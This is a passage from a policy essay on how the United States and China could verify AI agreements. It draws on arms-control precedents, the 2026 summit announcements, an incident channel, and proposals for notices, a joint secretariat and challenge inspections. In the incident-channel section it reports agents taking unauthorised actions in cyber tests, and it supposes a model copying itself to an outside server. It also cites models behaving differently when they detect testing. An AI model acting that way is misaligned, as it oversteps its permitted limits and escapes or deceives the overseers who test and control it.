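| START I | 58.7 | Ran its full 15 years, to 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Russia stopped inspections in 2022; expired in 2026 |
| INF | 53.7 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
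| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the sea floor) | 13.8 | In force |

The agreements with the strictest checks have ended, while the three with the weakest are still in force. Rivals demand strict checks on weapons they still want, and agreements on those weapons are the most likely to come under strain. By contrast, few governments wanted to put nuclear missiles on the sea floor. The pattern therefore doesn't show that inspections cause treaties to fail.

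Wan and colleagues found that agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. This fits the American and Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, in which inspectors examined only Iran, which received sanctions relief in return. The scores are also rough. They came from a two-day research event, and the Antarctic Treaty scored low even though its members may inspect any station there at any time.

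A fairer comparison would use cases where the desire for restraint was about the same and only the means of checking differed. The 1963 negotiations come close. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, but did not ban underground tests. This suggests the lack of acceptable checks limited what they were willing to sign. But weapons laboratories in both countries wanted to keep testing, so the two governments may not have wanted to ban underground tests even with inspections.

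Verification seems to have mattered less in other cases. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and both largely did so without a treaty or inspections. This is probably the best example of a voluntary measure that worked between rivals. But the Cold War was ending, and both men wanted to withdraw those weapons anyway.

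The Iran deal also failed despite good verification. IAEA inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying when the United States pulled out, partly because critics wanted limits on missiles and other things the deal didn't cover. Carnegie Endowment (2010) considered verification less vital than enforcement and the political relationship between states, since even perfect verification would not settle how to stop a state that chose to break the rules.

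On this record, verification has a limited role. Without it, two governments that want restraint may have to leave whatever they can't check out of an agreement, but it can't make a government want restraint. When both want restraint strongly, as in 1991, they may manage without verification for a while.

### Missiles, germs, reactors and chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker argues from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no harder than those that nuclear negotiators managed. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to start with an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly once leaders wanted to.

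Arms control agreements that started with incomplete systems have a mixed record. The American agency that trained inspectors for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty later supported the START treaties, so each agreement made the next one easier. The Biological Weapons Convention also started incomplete, and fifty years later its parties are still discussing whether to verify compliance at all. The INF Treaty began with binding rules and inspectors entitled to enter a rival's sites. If that made the difference, a small compulsory inspection scheme for AI would be a better start than a large voluntary one.

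AI also differs from missiles in ways that weaken the precedent. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it being cut up, but if a state agreed to delete a forbidden model, watching it wipe every disk in the building wouldn't tell them whether someone had kept a copy elsewhere. Arms control between the superpowers rested partly on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and Daley warns that a race for lasting dominance may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

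Biological research has more in common with AI, because the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work. The largest AI projects are still easier to find, but more efficient training would make AI more like the biological research that VEREX struggled with.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because uranium and plutonium leave traces. A swab from a wall may reveal work that ended years earlier. A chip that helped train a secret model last month looks the same as one that ran a chatbot, so someone has to record what a chip does while it runs. The amount of material needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable. The IAEA has used a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades, whereas a limit on AI training would need regular updates.

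The chemical weapons treaty may be the most useful precedent for access to companies, since its inspectors routinely enter private plants that make ordinary products. But those inspectors look for particular chemicals, while an AI inspector may have to judge what a model could be used for. Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for closer inspection more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data. Reports would be a start, but the BWC's experience suggests that someone must have a reason to read them and the right to check them.

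## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and what could follow

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Neither agreed to let the other check anything. Like AI companies that make safety pledges, each government decides what to disclose and can stop whenever it likes.

### Three summits

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). The Chinese government announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The American government at first announced nothing similar, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The two countries had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in 2024.

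The first session under Trump took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was convenient because the negotiators were already meeting. But trade officials are unlikely to settle how a network tap should work, and a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese State Council statement that calls it an "AI Dialogue". Otherwise the two texts match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces,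 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

| Summit | What the American side announced | What the Chinese side announced | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | At first, nothing about an AI dialogue | An AI dialogue | Its date and subjects |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | The same, with the next exchange in November | What counts as an incident |
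| Shenzhen, November | Support for minimum guardrails; human involvement in major military decisions | A call for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control | What the minimum is and how anyone would check it |

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" guardrails would mean, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

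It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session planned for November. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne covers what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen but mentions no separate session or exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The incident channel

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. The announcements also set no deadline for reporting one and no penalty for failing to report. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would exclude many other incidents.

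In August, for instance, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm, so probably none would have met the American definition. A Chinese official might still want to know about them, because an agent that ignores its limits in a test may do the same elsewhere.

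The channel would be most useful for incidents the other side can detect. If an AI agent running in China broke into an American water company, the company might notice, and American officials could ask whether the attack was deliberate. A quick and believable answer might prevent retaliation. But if a model in an American laboratory copied itself to an outside server and staff deleted the copy the next day, China would know only if the Americans told it, and telling it would mean admitting a failure and perhaps revealing how their security works.

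A quiet year on the channel could therefore mean that no incidents occurred or that nobody reported them. One way to tell is to compare the reports with incidents discovered independently. Suppose country A reports 12 incidents in a year, and country B learns of 10 through its own companies and spies. If 4 of those 10 are among A's 12, A has reported 40% of the incidents B can check, which suggests a true total of around 30. The real number is probably higher, since A has more reason to report incidents that it expects to leak.

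Each side also has to answer the other's messages. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could require each side to acknowledge a message within an hour and give a first answer within a day. Neither duty would reveal much, and a missed deadline would at least be easy to establish.

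### What each side objects to

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a Chinese case for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong accepts that frontier models pose real dangers but objects to who judges those dangers. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, the assessment relied mainly on standards that American institutions had written for American products. In Dong's view, access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, so terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve industrial policy by protecting certain companies and giving export controls "a respectable name".

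Dong also writes that an open safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure the United States, "however sincere it may be". Because each side's position hardens the other's, Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. Dong argues that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere should jointly decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require before a model is released. The checks would have to be continuous, because developers update models quickly and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

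American conduct partly supports the complaint. The June order that closed Mythos and Fable to foreigners applied regardless of anyone's safety record, and the White House has not published its framework for testing new models. But Dong mostly discusses models that developers submit for testing, and doesn't say whether China would admit foreign inspectors or how anyone would look for a secret project. Americans could also point out that DeepSeek scored zero on every question about safety evaluations in Abraham and Bucknall's survey.

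The Chinese government officially holds that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious, attributing the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

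American officials object mainly to limits and to international bodies that might impose them. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These objections follow from the view that safety depends on who is ahead. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a limit that slowed both countries equally would weaken that defence, and it would harm the United States more if China cheated.

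Staying ahead would not protect the United States from every danger, such as an accident in a Chinese laboratory whose effects spread abroad, and it would give China no evidence about what American laboratories are doing. Some verification is compatible with the American objection, because telling a rival about a large training run doesn't limit the run, and two governments can exchange such notices without a world regulator. In July, former American officials argued that talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That prospect also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

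So far, each government seems to want to be warned of the other's accidents, but neither seems to want inspectors. Both are also preparing for the talks to fail. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw this as a threat to the détente.

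### Research that rivals can share

Some cooperation on safety could help a rival build better models or weapons. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They find that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

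Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to develop jointly because good questions about nerve agents reveal what a country's chemists know. The design of a network tap reveals nothing about anyone's model, and both sides would have to examine it before using it anyway. Each side would learn from joint work how it might defeat the tap, but a treaty can't rely on a device that works only while the rival doesn't understand it.

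Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published a paper on American and Chinese verification by Shih and colleagues, including Saad Siddiqui, one of Bucknall's co-authors. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, oversight relies on people with a right to look and ask questions, such as inspectors and auditors; proof on evidence the other side can test for itself, such as a hash, a re-run of recorded work or a zero-knowledge proof; and infrastructure on equipment in the data centre, such as secure chips and network taps.

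Each approach covers a weakness in the others. An inspector can't see what a chip is computing, a proof covers only work that somebody recorded, and a tap misses data sent over a cable that bypasses it. None of the three would find an undeclared data centre.

Shih and colleagues write that these methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. Their paper shows that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on how to describe the problem, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

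### Steps beyond voluntary review

A sensible path would begin with the steps that reveal least. Each should also be useful by itself, because the next may never happen.

| Step | Who must consent | What it exposes | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing of methods | Both governments and the owner of a test site | How the instruments work and fail | Researchers continue with other countries |
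| Reciprocal notices with limited checks | Both governments; developers, if necessary under domestic law | The number and timing of large training runs | The other side stops sending notices |
| Technical secretariat with managed access | Both governments, data centre owners and the host country | Site layouts, chip counts and sampled records | The site's chips count as unaccounted for |
| Challenge procedure | Both governments in advance, including their armed forces | The challenger's suspicions and unrelated secrets in the building | The host must offer other evidence by a deadline |
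| Agreed consequences | Both governments and any countries that would apply penalties | Which losses each side fears most | The other side may suspend its own duties |

Engineers could start joint testing with a model whose weights are already public, so that neither side risks revealing secrets. A site in Singapore or Europe might be easier to arrange than one in the United States or China, though American export rules can still apply abroad. The consortium that the Institute for Progress has proposed could supply the American half of the testing team.

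The tests would have to run long enough to measure rare errors. To show that a method's false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the engineers would need about three million checks with no cheating and no false alarms, which would take a month at 100,000 checks a day. Each government should then take a turn trying to cheat. The American and Soviet scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 did not have to do this.

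### Notices with limited checks

Rivals already notify each other about weapons that no treaty between them limits. In September 2024, China notified the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. Such a notice is easy to give and reduces the risk that the other side will mistake a test for an attack.

A similar notice for AI could give the approximate size of a training run, when it began and who was responsible for it. Fixed thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, so each country could instead declare its 40 largest runs of the year, whatever their size. The list might still miss a small but very efficient run, and each government would need legal authority to collect the figures from its companies.

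Each side could then choose four of the other's 40 runs at random and ask for more evidence, such as the site's power readings or a re-run of a few intervals. If a country had understated the size of ten runs, the chance of catching at least one would be 70%, but it would fall to 10% if the country had understated only one. Neither check would find a run missing from the list, so each side would still need its own satellites and informants. A notice would make their findings more useful by giving each side a specific claim to compare them with.

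If one side stopped sending notices, the other could stop too, and both would be back where they are now. That makes exchanging notices safe to try, but it gives neither side much protection against a rival that no longer cares about receiving them.

### A technical secretariat

Once inspectors and monitoring equipment are involved, someone has to store the hashes, choose the samples, maintain the devices and investigate errors. Neither government would leave this work to the other, but a joint secretariat could do it with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese, and specialists from countries both governments accept.

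Brazil and Argentina, once rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, offer a small-scale precedent. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. But by then both countries had returned to civilian rule and had spent several years improving relations. The agency strengthened a reconciliation that had already begun, whereas a secretariat for the United States and China would have to work without one.

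To meet Kratsios's objection, the secretariat should have no power to write rules and should measure only what the two governments have agreed to measure. China's preference for the United Nations would be harder to satisfy, though the two countries could report to the UN and let others join later. The secretariat should send its technical findings to both governments at the same time, without a vote, and leave them to decide what the findings mean. If findings needed consensus, either government could block an unwelcome one, as Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar lists.

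If the host closed a whole site instead of offering managed access, the secretariat could count every chip there as unaccounted for. A site with 20,000 H100s provides 7.3 million chip-days a year, enough for two and a half runs of 10^26 operations. The refusal would then count against the host even if nobody accused it of lying. An honest government could still keep a few military sites closed, as long as the unaccounted-for total stayed small. But if its army used a large share of its chips, this rule would make agreement difficult.

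### Challenges and penalties

Governments are reluctant to request challenge inspections, so an AI agreement could copy New START and give each side a small yearly quota, say six visits, that it could use without stating a reason. A visit based on a spy's report would then look like any other, which would protect the inspecting side's sources. The limit would discourage governments from using their visits just to look around.

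For a suspicious site, the two sides could begin with a written question and move on to outside measurements before inspectors entered. But if the process took 30 days, a site with 100,000 H100s could finish the 10^26 run before they arrived, while a site with 10,000 would have done only about a tenth of it. The deadlines should therefore depend on the suspected site's size. For the largest sites, inspectors might have to be outside within a day or two, watching for lorries and recording power use while the governments argued.

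An honest host might also refuse, so the agreement could require the host to offer an alternative, such as a visit by third-country inspectors or a temporary cut in the site's power supply. If the host rejected every alternative, the secretariat would report a failure to cooperate, which is easier to establish than a secret training run.

A penalty deters cheating only if the would-be cheat expects it to be imposed. With a 70% chance of detection, a penalty that always follows detection has to be about 1.4 times the cheat's gain. If the other government imposed it only half the time, it would have to be about 2.9 times the gain. An automatic penalty can therefore deter cheating more effectively than a larger one that needs a new political decision.

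Cutting off American chips would be an obvious penalty if China broke an agreement, but China would not lose much. The United States already withholds its best chips, and Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" even for the H200s that China may buy, because China was trying to build up its own industry. For the threat to work, the United States would probably first have to sell better chips to monitored sites, then stop if China broke the agreement. Many American officials would see those sales as giving up part of their lead.

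China could threaten to restrict rare earths, the metals it put under export controls in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Each country could then cut off a supply that the other wants. But both already use these supplies as leverage in their trade dispute, and a government that expects restrictions whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. The agreement would therefore have to protect a set level of trade from unrelated disputes.

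### Countries that make and host the chips

The United States and China could not account for the world's chips by themselves. They would need production records from Taiwan and South Korea, and information from the Netherlands about the machines that make the most advanced chips. Countries that rent out computing would have to report large customers or admit inspectors. Their companies would reveal prices, customers and production problems, and might want trade benefits or protection from sanctions in return. If a major supplier refused, the accounts would be incomplete even if the United States and China behaved honestly.

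Taiwan is the most difficult case because the Chinese government claims the island and would not sign an agreement with Taiwan's government as an equal. But the International Atomic Energy Agency applies nuclear safeguards in Taiwan without recognising its government, and TSMC could similarly give production records to the secretariat under an arrangement that left the island's status aside. Taipei and Beijing would both have to tolerate the arrangement, and TSMC would need assurance that rival manufacturers would not get its data.

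Third countries are also under pressure to choose a side. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao said nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service (2026). China had formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South. Each group would see a chip registry run by the other as an intelligence operation.

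Britain hopes to bring the two sides into a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These are broad principles, and signing them would not necessarily require a country to admit anyone to a data centre.

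The American government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and a compact without the United States or China would not cover the main rivalry. The compact's most useful contribution could be a modest one, an agreement among all its members on what counts as an AI incident and how soon to report it. The American and Chinese officials who run the incident channel could then adopt the same definition without first accepting each other's inspectors.
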